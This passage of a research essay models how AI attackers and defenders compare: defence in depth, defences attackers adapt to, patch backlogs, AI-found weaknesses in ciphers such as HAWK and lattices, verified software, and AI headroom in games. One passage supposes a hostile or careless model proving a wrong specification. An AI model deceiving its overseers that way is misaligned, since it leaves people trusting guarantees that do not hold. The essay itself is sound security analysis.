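Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same rise and fall in a model of a ground invasion. They assume that an attacker needs a larger force than the defender at one point to break through, and that only a limited number of troops can fight effectively at each point. For example, a border might have ten points, a limit of one unit of force at each, and a required advantage of two to one. If each side has one unit in total, the defender must spread it across the border, with 0.1 of a unit at each point. The attacker masses at one point and gets 0.8 of a unit through. With two units on each side, 1.2 units get through. With five, the defender can place half a unit at every point, and no attackers get through.

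Four conditions are together enough to produce this pattern:

1. Full coverage of one line of attack stops attacks along it.
2. With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every line at once.
3. At some lower level of investment, the attacker can outmatch the defender on at least one line.
4. The attack as a whole succeeds only if it succeeds somewhere.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. In a standard model by Alan Washburn and Moshe Kress, which Garfinkel and Dafoe use, an attacker fires A missiles and the defender shares D interceptors equally among them. Each interceptor destroys its target with probability P, and a missile that survives hits the ship with probability Q. The expected number of hits is

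E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose P, the chance that an interceptor stops its missile, is 80%, every surviving missile hits, and the defender fires one interceptor at each missile. Ten missiles then produce two hits on average, and 100 produce 20, so the attacker keeps gaining as both sides add missiles and interceptors equally. To reverse this, the defender would have to fill the air around the ship so densely that no missile could pass, but the interceptors would get in one another's way and a ship could not carry enough of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe think this kind of saturation is more plausible with defensive drones, though far from certain.

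They leave deceptive e-mails and pathogens to later work. The second condition looks hard to meet in both cases. An employer cannot remove every way of deceiving its staff, and a vaccine against one pathogen may do nothing against the next, whereas a software company can remove a flaw from every new copy of a program. The strongest mathematical argument for eventual defence therefore fits software better than the other domains.

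### Layers against an attacker who learns

A defender who cannot find every flaw can use defence in depth, which means layering several safeguards so that breaking one is not enough. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2025) asks how many layers a defender would need against huge numbers of AI attackers. Existing worms and botnets repeat the same method, so their attempts against a given target usually all fail or all succeed. Lohn instead considers attackers creative enough to make each attempt different.

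In the simplest version, an attack must get past all n layers at once. If each layer fails with probability p, one attack succeeds with probability p^n, and the chance that at least one of N attacks succeeds is

L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

If a defence has ten layers and each fails 43% of the time, the total risk from five attacks is about 0.1%. Each added layer multiplies the number of attacks the defence can withstand at that risk by 1/0.43, or about 2.3, so about 17 more layers would keep the risk the same against five million attacks. But if better attackers raised each layer's failure rate to 90%, the defender would need 81 layers in total to keep the risk from the original five attacks at 0.1%.

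In Lohn's other main case, the attacker has a memory, so a layer stays open to it once broken. The attacker tries to break the first layer until it succeeds, then starts on the next. Every layer will eventually fall unless the defender detects the attacker first. Each failed try has a chance d of being detected. If the defender detects the attacker, the attacker has to leave, and the defender repairs every broken layer.

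An attacker with probability p of breaking a layer on each try fails (1 − p)/p times on average before succeeding. If each failure has probability d of being detected, Lohn puts the chance of getting past all n layers undetected at (1 − d)^(n(1 − p)/p). In Lohn's example, there are 15 layers, and p and d are both 5%. The attacker fails 19 times per layer on average, or 285 times in all, so the chance of getting through undetected is 0.95^285, or about 1 in 2.2 million. With 100,000 separate attackers, the chance that at least one gets through undetected is a little over 4%.

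This example is too optimistic because attackers do not all need the average number of tries. A few are lucky, and these are the ones most likely to get through unnoticed. Averaging over every possible number of failures gives each attacker a chance of

(p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)))^n

For Lohn's 15 layers this is about 1 in 22,000, and the chance that at least one of the 100,000 attackers gets through is about 99%. The defender needs 22 layers to bring that second chance below 5%. The table compares the two formulas. Only the 15 layers in the first row come from Lohn's paper; the other figures are new calculations.

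| Attackers | Chance of breaking a layer per try | Layers needed, Lohn's formula | Layers needed, allowing for luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5% | 15 | 22 |
| 10 million | 5% | 20 | 29 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 32 | 39 |
| 100,000 | 50% | 283 | 297 |

Offsetting a hundredfold increase in the number of attackers requires five to seven more layers. Doubling each attacker's chance of success per try requires 17 more, and raising it to 50% requires well over 250 more. A few more layers can therefore offset many more attackers, but adding layers is a poor defence against much more skilled ones. A skilled attacker fails few times, so the defender has few chances to notice it.

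The size of the effect depends on what the defender can detect. If a successful try is as likely to raise the alarm as a failed one, the corrected figures for 100,000 attackers become 21 layers at 5% and 145 at 50%. That is still far more than an organisation could run. Lohn notes that each safeguard costs money and gets in its users' way. Against high-quality attackers, a better investment would be detection that does not depend on the attacker making mistakes, or layers that stay hard to break however clever the attacker is.

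Lohn models speed separately, assuming that the defender detects intruders at a steady rate and the attacker needs a set time to pass each layer. Doubling the speed of both sides then leaves the odds of a single attack succeeding unchanged. The attacker can make more attacks in a given period, but a few extra layers can compensate. The danger comes when only the attacker speeds up. Suppose the defender detects an intruder once, on average, in the time it takes to pass one layer. The chance of passing 15 layers undetected is then e^−15, or about 1 in 3.3 million. If the attacker becomes twice as fast and the defender does not, the chance rises to e^−7.5, or about 1 in 1,800.

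Defenders can slow an attacker down by locking accounts after several wrong passwords, limiting how fast data leaves the network or requiring a person to approve risky actions. Some steps of an attack, such as encrypting a hard drive, already run as fast as the equipment allows, so they take the same time whether a person or an AI gives the command.

### When one fault opens several layers

All these calculations multiply the probabilities for each layer, which is correct only if the layers fail independently. Real safeguards often share a component. For example, an attacker who steals an administrator's password may be able to switch off the firewall, the monitoring software and the backups together. Fifteen products that rely on one login system therefore offer much less protection than fifteen independent layers.

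Even a rare shared fault can dominate the risk. If each attacker has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a way round every layer at once, the chance that at least one of 100,000 attackers succeeds is about 9.5%. Adding layers reduces that figure only if the new layers are free of the fault. Superhuman ability would matter a great deal here, because an attacker that understands the whole system better than its designers may find connections they overlooked. Defenders can respond by making the layers different in kind, with separate suppliers, passwords and staff.

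Lohn also assumes that attackers do not tell one another what they have broken. Human criminals have a reason to keep quiet, since defenders may be listening and could repair the damage. Copies of a single AI working for one owner would have less reason for secrecy and could pool what they learned. However, Lohn also leaves out a benefit to the defender, whose patch or changed password after one attack shuts out every other attacker relying on the same weakness.

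### Defences that lose their effect

Lohn's p stays the same throughout an attack, but real attackers study the defences in front of them. If a bank buys an excellent detector of forged e-mails, forgers will test their e-mails against it until some pass. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, builds this adaptation into a contest between an attacker who invests a in AI and a defender who invests d. The chance of a breach is

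q = q0 h(a) / (q0 h(a) + (1 − q0)(1 + δ(a) d s))

Here q0 is the chance of a breach before either side uses AI, and s measures how much useful warning information the defender has. The function h(a) starts at 1 and rises as AI makes attacks stronger. The function δ(a) measures how much each unit of defensive AI achieves, and falls as the attacker adapts. Bono calls the share of effectiveness that the defence has lost the "adversarial discount".

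An example with invented numbers shows the two effects separately. Suppose q0 is 20% and the defender's investment makes δ(a)ds equal to 4 before the attacker responds. The chance of a breach falls to 4.8%. If the attacker's AI then doubles attack strength, so that h(a) is 2, the chance rises to 9.1%. If it also halves the deployed defence's effectiveness, the chance becomes 14.3%. The defender is still safer than before investing, but has lost more than half of the improvement.

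The more AI a defender has in place, the more an attacker gains by finding ways round it, so defensive spending can increase the attacker's spending. Bono shows that this need not escalate endlessly. Under certain conditions, including that defences do not erode too fast, both sides move towards a single stable outcome from any starting point. When defences erode quickly, however, both sides spend heavily at that outcome and the attacker does not give up.

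Defenders could use AI to look for flaws in their own systems and repair whatever it finds. Bono expects this to reduce the discount but not remove it, partly because a defender's repairs must not break live systems, as Dave Chismon pointed out.

Bono does not measure how fast δ falls in practice. It should fall quickly for a detector that looks for familiar patterns, because the attacker can change the pattern, and slowly for an offline backup.

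### Pooling warnings

A large organisation has many attack surfaces, Bono's term for the places where an attacker can get in, such as e-mail, laptops and cloud accounts. Security staff can examine only a limited number of alerts, so if they treat every surface separately, each new one leaves less attention for the rest. But suspicious activity on one surface can also be a warning about another. For example, a strange login on a laptop may explain an odd request to the payroll system.

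To compare the two sides, Bono divides the effect of a little more AI for the attacker by the effect of a little more for the defender. Below 1, this arms race ratio favours the defender. Before either side has invested, and with a fixed amount of attention spread over N surfaces, it is

R0 = αN / (δ0 s (1 + γ(N − 1)))

Here α is the initial strength of AI for attack, δ0 is the initial effectiveness of AI for defence, and γ is the share of each surface's information that helps protect the others. The table assumes that α is 1 and δ0 × s is 2, so the defender has a two-to-one advantage when there is only one surface.

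| Surfaces | No sharing (γ = 0) | 10% sharing | 50% sharing | Full sharing (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.6 | 0.91 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

With full sharing, N cancels out of the formula because every surface benefits from all the defender's information. Even 10% sharing makes a large difference when there are 100 surfaces. If automated systems can process the extra alerts using few resources, new surfaces dilute the defender's attention less and the attacker gains less from them.

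The cancellation applies to the value of the next unit of investment, not to the total danger. If each surface has a 2% chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach is 18% with ten surfaces and 87% with a hundred. Pooled warnings can keep the 2% from rising, but the organisation's total risk still grows with the number of surfaces.

Bono's proof covers one organisation that connects its own warnings. The case for pooling warnings between organisations is an economic argument built on that proof. An AI running the same campaign against hundreds of companies leaves traces that look unimportant at each company but form a pattern when combined. Every member of a sharing scheme would benefit from seeing that pattern, but each pays for its own contribution, so companies will tend to share too little. They may also spend too much on private protection that only diverts the attacker to another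 company. If the scheme works, it would offset one advantage of an attacker with many copies, because each extra attack would also give defenders information.

Shared warnings are less effective against an attacker who needs only one quiet step. Bono suggests that pooling warnings well might push attackers from complex campaigns towards simple ones, which leave fewer traces but are less powerful. A government after a valuable secret would probably change its method and continue. Pooling also cannot stop an attacker from first compromising a supplier whose software then carries the attack to its customers, although it may help those customers detect what the intruder does next.

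### New flaws and slow repairs

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the number of flaws never rises above the initial 100, and a flaw stops being a danger as soon as the defender finds it. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) examines both simplifications more closely. It focuses on AI systems, where an attack may be a misleading instruction hidden in a document, but much of the mathematics also applies to ordinary software.

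They prove that a defender will eventually close every line of attack if there are finitely many, each has at least some fixed chance of discovery in every round of testing, repairs work, and later updates do not undo them. With N lines of attack and a discovery chance of at least ε per round, the defender will have closed them all with probability at least 1 − δ after

t = ln(N / δ) / ε rounds

where δ is now the acceptable chance of failure. For 100 lines, a 5% chance of discovery and 99% confidence, that means 185 rounds. For 10,000 lines it means 277, so even a hundredfold larger problem takes only half as long again. But a flaw that the defender's tools can never find has a discovery chance of zero, and the guarantee disappears.

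It also fails if the number of possible attacks keeps growing. The defender may eventually block each attack, but at any moment some other attack still works, and a persistent attacker needs only one. New software features and AI-written code could keep real systems in this state, where defences cover most attacks but never all of them.

Defenders can finish much sooner if each repair closes a whole family of attacks. Suppose there are 100 lines of attack and the defender examines one at random in each round, possibly one already fixed. Fixing them one at a time takes about 519 rounds on average. If they fall into ten families of ten and each repair closes a whole family, the average drops to about 29 rounds. Better AI might therefore help defenders more by identifying the common cause of many flaws than by finding individual flaws faster.

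Finding flaws is useful only if someone then fixes them. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models discovery and patching as separate bottlenecks, and the number of attackers targeting a flaw as a population that can grow until the patch arrives. In the simplest kind of queue, a team that can repair ten flaws a week and receives eight has about four waiting or in progress on average. If AI raises arrivals to 9.5 a week, the average backlog rises to 19, and if arrivals exceed ten a week, the backlog grows without limit. Discovery can therefore make a defender less safe for a while if attackers learn of the same flaws before the repairs are ready.

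Firefox's team now spends 27% of its engineering effort on fixing security flaws, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026). It has also released updates more often since September. Most organisations have no comparable team, and in practice patching is often delayed by weeks.

Majumdar and Chavan separate the speed of discovery from the speed of repair after a break-in. For a given amount of searching by the attacker, faster repair does not make a compromise less likely. It makes the compromise shorter, and therefore less profitable. In their model an attacker gives up when

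m × μ ≥ v × r / c

where m is the defender's rate of discovery, μ is the rate of repair after a compromise, v is the value to the attacker of each unit of time inside, r is how productive the attacker's searching is, and c is what the searching costs. If AI makes the search ten times cheaper, the product on the left must also rise tenfold, for instance by making discovery and repair each about 3.2 times faster. That is much harsher than Lohn's result, in which a few layers compensate for a hundredfold increase in attackers. It also presumes an attacker who weighs cost against profit and needs time inside. An attacker who can do irreparable damage in five minutes gains just as much if the repair takes an hour or a month.

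### Unequal access to AI

The worked examples of Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula assumed equal effort on both sides, but many defenders will get AI later than their attackers. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) compares cases in which AI makes the work four times faster. When only the attackers have AI, successful exploitation more than quadruples, because flaws arrive faster and attackers exploit them faster, while the defender repairs them no faster than before.

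Defenders' access to AI tools depends partly on whether they trust them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI security tools lack standard quality tests, which makes them hard to adopt in critical sectors where a mistake could be dangerous. Attackers do not face this constraint, so a hospital may be slower to use the same model than the criminals who threaten it.

Organisations with weak security may also have been protected by a shortage of attackers. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies the offence-defence balance to organisations that lag behind in security, and observes that there are more vulnerabilities than attackers can exploit. If AI lets attackers exploit more of them, a company that has stayed safe because nobody had time to attack it could become a target even if its own defences stay the same.

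## Defences that rest on proof: encryption and verified software

In nearly all the models above, a more skilled attacker is more likely to succeed. A mathematical proof could remove that advantage, because even the most intelligent attacker can't do what is logically impossible. Such a proof exists for one old method of encryption. The encryption that protects the internet has no such proof, and people trust it because decades of attempts to break it have failed. Engineers have also proved that a few programs do what their written descriptions require, but this helps only as far as the descriptions are right.

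### A cipher that no intelligence can break

To use a one-time pad, the sender and receiver share a random key as long as the message and use it only once. The sender counts A as 0 and Z as 25, then adds each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message, going back to A after Z. The key XMCKLQ turns ATTACK into XFVKNA, and the key UBQGAX turns DEFEND into XFVKNA too. Someone who intercepts XFVKNA can find a key for every possible six-letter message, and has no reason to prefer one key to another.

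The mathematician Claude Shannon published a proof of this in 1949. In symbols,

P(M | C) = P(M)

where M is the message and C is the encrypted text. Seeing C does not change the probability of any message, so even a superintelligence with unlimited computing power would learn nothing about the contents.

Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy requires a key at least as long as the message. A company sending a terabyte of backups would first have to deliver a terabyte of random key by another safe route. The proof that a one-time pad is secure also assumes that the key is never reused. Soviet agencies broke this condition in the 1940s by reusing some of their pads, and American codebreakers used the repetition to read some of the messages.

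### Guessing a 128-bit key

Ordinary encryption uses a short key many times. The most widely used cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), can use a key of 128 bits. An attacker who tried 10^18 keys a second would need

2^128 / 10^18 ≈ 3.4 × 10^20 seconds ≈ 1.1 × 10^13 years

to try them all, or about 11 trillion years. A million such attackers working together would still need 11 million years. And if attackers become a thousand times faster, the defender can cancel the gain by adding ten bits to the key, which costs almost nothing. Few defences have such a favourable offence-defence balance.

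But the calculation covers only guessing. An attacker could steal the key, trick a user into revealing the message, or exploit a mistake in the code. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found such mistakes in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that programmers use for encryption.

A better algorithm could also make guessing unnecessary, and nobody has proved that none exists. A general proof that short keys can be secure would settle the P versus NP question, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Checking a guessed key is quick, so if P equals NP, finding the key might be quick too. But Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that the danger would depend on how efficient the algorithm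 was.

Public-key encryption, which lets a browser and a website agree on a secret without any earlier contact, is probably the kind of encryption most at risk from a better algorithm. It relies on calculations that are easy to do and hard to undo. RSA, for example, depends on the difficulty of splitting a huge number into its prime factors. Such problems have a lot of mathematical structure, which a clever attacker may find a way to exploit.

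### AI and two old assumptions

In October 2026 AI overturned two hypotheses that many computer scientists had relied on for years. The 3SUM hypothesis concerned deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, which takes about n^2 steps with the textbook method. The all-pairs shortest paths hypothesis concerned finding the shortest route between every pair of n points, which takes about n^3 steps. Researchers had managed only tiny improvements on these methods, and the hypotheses held that nobody could lower either exponent.

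*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both, lowering the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. Claude discovered the underlying algorithm, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and extended. Claude also verified the main results in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

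The practical gain is tiny. Ignoring constant factors, the new method for 3SUM is faster by a factor of n^0.0008, which saves about 1.6% of the work for a billion numbers. It would halve the work only for a list of about 10^376 numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. No widely used cipher depends on either problem, and ciphers have a large safety margin. If the exponent of the 128-bit key search fell in the same proportion as that of 3SUM, to about 127.95, the search would take only 3.5% less time than the 11 trillion years.

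But the result does weaken the argument that a problem must be hard because nobody has solved it. Claude's algorithm adapts a method from 1982, which uses an identity from 1981, so the main ideas had been available for more than 40 years. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed. Experts who learn the same techniques tend to overlook the same possibilities, so many failed attempts may be much weaker evidence that a problem is hard than they seem.

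The discovery also quickly led to faster methods for many other problems. Researchers had already shown that a faster method for any of certain problems, including the one for which Claude found a fast algorithm, would give faster methods for 3SUM and shortest paths. They had taken this as evidence that those problems were hard too. Much of the internet's encryption similarly depends on a few hard problems, so one discovery could expose many systems at once. Extra layers of defence would be much less useful if they shared this fault.

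### AI attacks on modern ciphers

AI has also found weaknesses in modern ciphers directly. These results are separate from the solutions to historical ciphers that people found with AI in autumn 2026. Most of those ciphers date from long before computers. The table covers the main published results on modern ciphers, including those in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026).

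| Algorithm | Where people use it | What AI found in 2026 | Effect on systems in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK | Nowhere yet; a candidate for a US standard | Cost of recovering the smallest type of key fell from 2^64 to 2^38 | None |
| AES-128 | Almost everywhere | Attack on 7 of its 10 rounds became 200–800 times faster | None |
| LEA | Low-power devices | Practical attack on 13 of its 24 rounds | None |
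| RSA with 1024-bit keys | Old systems | Cheaper ways to forge signatures and factor keys | Old keys are weaker; 2048-bit keys remain secure |
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA | New standards meant to resist quantum computers | A quantum attack that gains only at very large key sizes | None at present |

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message or published a file. It had survived two years of public expert review when Mythos Preview found an attack on it in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. The researcher who directed the work was not an expert in this type of cryptography. Earlier work had shown that a certain hidden symmetry would make an attack possible, but nobody knew whether HAWK had a usable one until Mythos found it. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), a separate team using GPT-5.6 attacked HAWK by a different mathematical route.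 *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme.

Anthropic says the attack cuts HAWK's key strength roughly in half. An attack that did the same to a 128-bit key would shorten a search at 10^18 guesses a second from 11 trillion years to 18 seconds.

AES held up much better. It scrambles a message in repeated rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full cipher has. The attack on the seven-round version requires the defender to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing, which would take over a million years at 10^18 a second. Even if someone found a way to break the full cipher 800 times faster than by trying every key, it would still take about 14 billion years at the same rate.

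### When the structure becomes useful

ML-KEM, originally called Kyber, hides secrets in lattices, which are grids with hundreds of dimensions. Its designers gave the lattices a repeating structure to keep keys small. In June 2026 the cr.yp.to blog (2026) quoted Kyber's official security analysis, which stated that the best known attacks did not use this structure. Five months later Anthropic published an attack that used it.

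The attack is impractical at the sizes people use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that it would take far more than 2^1000 operations on a quantum computer, well above the number for older attacks that are also impractical. But security grows more slowly with size against the new attack. The older attacks take a number of steps that grows exponentially with n, the size of each structured part, whereas the new attack takes about n^O(log n) steps. Raising n from 256 to 1,024 would roughly quadruple the exponent of an exponential attack, but the exponent of n^(log n) would grow by only about 56%. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding more parts, so this advantage doesn't apply directly to them.

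The panel expects researchers to improve the attack but does not know whether they can make it practical. OpenAI has also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, another long-standing assumption about hard problems. The panel notes that this has already led to slightly faster theoretical attacks on structured lattices by ordinary computers. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) reports that Anthropic now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices, although it still considers both standards among the strongest available. Anthropic found no improved attack on lattices without the extra structure, and some of its other results strengthened the theory behind them.

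### A weakness that nobody has described

The details of the most serious finding for current systems are still secret. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at both companies, working separately with unreleased models, had discovered flaws in the mathematics of some encryption algorithms that the internet relies on. The companies said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards, but they did not name the algorithms or publish the methods. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to those standards.

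The cryptographer Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common kind of public-key encryption, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. As a stopgap, the NSA recommends an older list of algorithms that includes 384-bit curves and RSA but no 256-bit curves. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, notes that the list dates from 2015. The omission of 256-bit curves is therefore only weak evidence about what the companies found in 2026.

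Replacing an algorithm is slow because software at both ends of a connection has to change. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but are now aiming for the first half of 2027. Other defenders started earlier. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, a large network company. Browsers typically pair it with an older algorithm so that an attacker has to break both, a form of defence in depth. But if the older algorithm uses a 256-bit curve and Valsorda is right, the pair may now be little stronger than ML-KEM alone.

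Recoverability is also poor because an attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them once the encryption can be broken. Changing the algorithm doesn't protect copies the attacker already has. If a hospital needs three years to change its encryption and its records must stay private for 20 years, an attack on the old encryption at any time in the next 23 years could expose records that should still be private.

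The cryptographer Matthew Green argued in July that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, because the world is already choosing and installing new ones (quoted in Willison, 2026). He made an exception for the possibility that AI would undermine all the hard problems that encryption relies on. In a milder case, which theorists call Minicrypt, ciphers such as AES could still be secure but public-key encryption would be impossible. People could still communicate secretly, but they would have to share keys in advance, for example by meeting in person.

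### Programs with a proof

Proofs can also protect the code itself. In formal verification, engineers write a specification in precise logic and prove that the code meets it for every possible input, whereas testing shows only that the code works for the inputs someone tried.

The best-known example is seL4, a small kernel (the core of an operating system) that keeps programs on the same computer apart. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a proof covering about 8,700 lines of its code. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools. It rules out whole classes of common flaws, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, so the defender does not have to find them one at a time.

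DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested the approach in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. At first a red team, a group paid to attack a system to test it, could easily take over an uncrewed Boeing helicopter called Little Bird. Engineers then rebuilt its software using seL4 and other verified parts. In a later test, the red team had six weeks and started with access to the part of the computer that ran the camera, but it could not break out and interfere with the flight.

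A failed attack by a few people is normally weak evidence that a superhuman attacker would also fail. Here, though, the proof applies to every attacker who stays within its assumptions, including a superhuman one. The test was most useful for checking the routes the proof left out, and a superhuman attacker might search those much more thoroughly.

### Cheaper proofs and what they leave out

Such a proof took 20 person-years for a small kernel, which few organisations could afford. AI could change this. In 30 hours, Claude converted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, which suggests that the work needed to write proofs is falling fast. Verifying software is a different task, though, because the specification of an operating system takes thousands of lines, compared with one for the theorem, and somebody has to decide what it should require.

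Defenders also do not need to trust the AI that writes a proof. A proof checker accepts only steps that follow from the rules, whoever wrote them. This partly answers Kokotajlo's question about where defenders would get loyal AI, because even a hostile model could not get a false proof past a sound checker. Checking by machine also saves people time. Mythos took a week to find its attack on seven-round AES, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

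A hostile or careless model could prove the wrong thing. For example, if a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that deletes the whole list meets it. Anthropic's lattice papers are open to a similar problem. Lean confirmed the proofs of the formal statements, but Martin reports that only AI models had compared those statements with the papers. People can reduce this risk by reading the statements themselves, which is usually far less work than checking the proofs.

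A specification also describes an idealised computer. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many processors that let ordinary programs read memory reserved for the kernel. The seL4 proof assumes that the hardware behaves as described, so seL4's developers had to add a separate protection against Meltdown. Errors in a specification's mathematics also carry over to the program, so even a perfect implementation of HAWK's specification would have had HAWK's weakness.

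A proof also cannot show whether an authorised person is making a mistake. If an attacker persuades a bank employee to approve a fraudulent payment, strong encryption will protect the order in transit and verified software will carry it out exactly as specified.

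## Contests between AI and human experts

Most of what defenders rely on, including their own judgement, has not been proven secure. How far a superhuman attacker could outperform them in these areas depends partly on headroom, the room for improvement above the best human performance. Headroom is clearest to measure in contests such as games and races, because both sides follow the same rules and try to win, and years of results show how strong the human players are.

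Chess uses the Elo rating system, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result. A player whose rating is d points higher can expect this share of the points, counting a draw as half:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points predicts a score of 64%, a lead of 400 predicts 91%, and a lead of 700 predicts 98%.

### How far ahead AI gets

The highest chess rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The best chess programs are rated around 3,600, although the comparison is rough because those ratings come mostly from games between programs. If the ratings were directly comparable, Carlsen at his peak would be expected to score fewer than two points in 100 games against these programs. Lichess, an online chess site, reported a match in which the grandmaster Andrew Tang scored 4 points out of 44 against an early version of the program Leela Chess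 Zero. That score corresponds to a gap of 400 rating points, and Leela has improved a great deal since.

The gap in Go grew even faster. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, and by the end of 2017 the company had a version that it rated more than 1,400 points higher than the one that had played Lee. The new version won all 100 games against the old one.

AI's lead is much smaller in Generals.io, an online war game in which players raise armies on a grid and try to capture each other's general. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent that trained by playing against itself for seven days on four graphics processors. Over two months on the game's public ladder, it came first in all ten weekly standings. It beat Mithraaaa, whom the game's community regards as the best player of all time, by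 189 games to 67, and shimatetsu, another top player, by 32 to 18. Each player gets one move per half-second turn, so the agent could not win simply by moving more often.

A score of 189–67 is 74%, which is equivalent to a lead of about 180 Elo points. When Straka and colleagues recalculated Elo ratings for the whole ladder, the agent led the next player by 137 to 156 points.

A better program could probably beat Mithraaaa more often than this one did, although luck could be keeping the gap small, since the game places the generals and the mountains at random. If luck alone decided 40% of games, even a perfect player could win no more than about 80% against a competent one, a lead of 240 points. But the agent won 88% of its games against people rated below 80 on the ladder's own scale, which suggests that luck decides at most about 23% of games. The agent is also small, and an earlier program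 by two of the same researchers had only reached the top 25. The narrow lead may just mean that AI has only recently passed the best humans at this game.

Even a narrow lead can matter a lot if the weaker side has to win every time. Mithraaaa won 26% of the games, and a defender with the same win rate would win ten in a row about once in 660,000 attempts.

### Hidden information

In some games, hiding information removes the advantage of skill entirely. Someone who picks at random in rock-paper-scissors will on average win as often as they lose, even against a superintelligence, because there is no pattern to predict. A guard who rolls dice to decide when to patrol uses the same principle.

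Hidden information has slowed AI's progress in more complicated games but has not stopped it. In the board game Stratego, players cannot see the ranks of their opponent's pieces. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) described a DeepMind program that reached the top three on an online platform but did not clearly surpass the best people. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ataraxos, which Straka and colleagues call superhuman at Stratego. The same low-cost methods produced the first superhuman program for Barrage Stratego, a variant of the game.

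Hidden information also leaves room for large differences in skill. In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their own pieces occupy or can move to. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) reports that the program Obscuro scored 85.1% in 1,000 games against the previous best program, a lead of about 300 rating points. Obscuro then played 20 games against the top human player, who had a night to study the first ten before playing the rest. The researchers concluded that Obscuro was superhuman.

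A strong player can also work out much of what an opponent is hiding. The Generals.io scoreboard shows each side's total land and troops, which the agent uses as clues. One part of its neural network seemed to track the opponent's hidden general. After the armies had met but before the agent had seen the general, this part focused on the correct area of the map or one next to it on 79% of turns, compared with 12% for a random guess. This suggests that keeping a computer network's layout secret may protect it less than defenders expect if traffic volumes or job advertisements give clues.

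### Extra pieces against greater skill

In odds chess, the stronger player starts without some pieces, which shows how much extra material it takes to make up for lesser skill. The chess engine Leela has special versions for these games, trained using a model of how people play. They choose moves that lead to positions where a person is likely to go wrong, which may not be the best moves against a perfect opponent.

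Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports a match in which 19 people had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at the pace of blitz chess, in which each player has only a few minutes. The table compares the results with those of faster games. The last column gives the rating at which a person would be expected to score half the points. International masters are typically rated about 2,400, and grandmasters 2,500 or more.

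| Piece Leela gives up | Human's thinking time | Human opponents | Leela's results | Break-even rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two knights | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | Mostly young players | 1 win, 3 draws, 1 loss | 1,743 from the results; about 2,000 estimated for adults |
| Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | Average rating 2,166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses | 2,321 from the results; about 2,400 estimated |
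| Knight | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | One master, one club player | 2 wins | About 2,600 estimated |
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses | 2,909 |
| Queen, in return for one knight | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | Mostly international masters and grandmasters | Only one player came out ahead | 2,582 |

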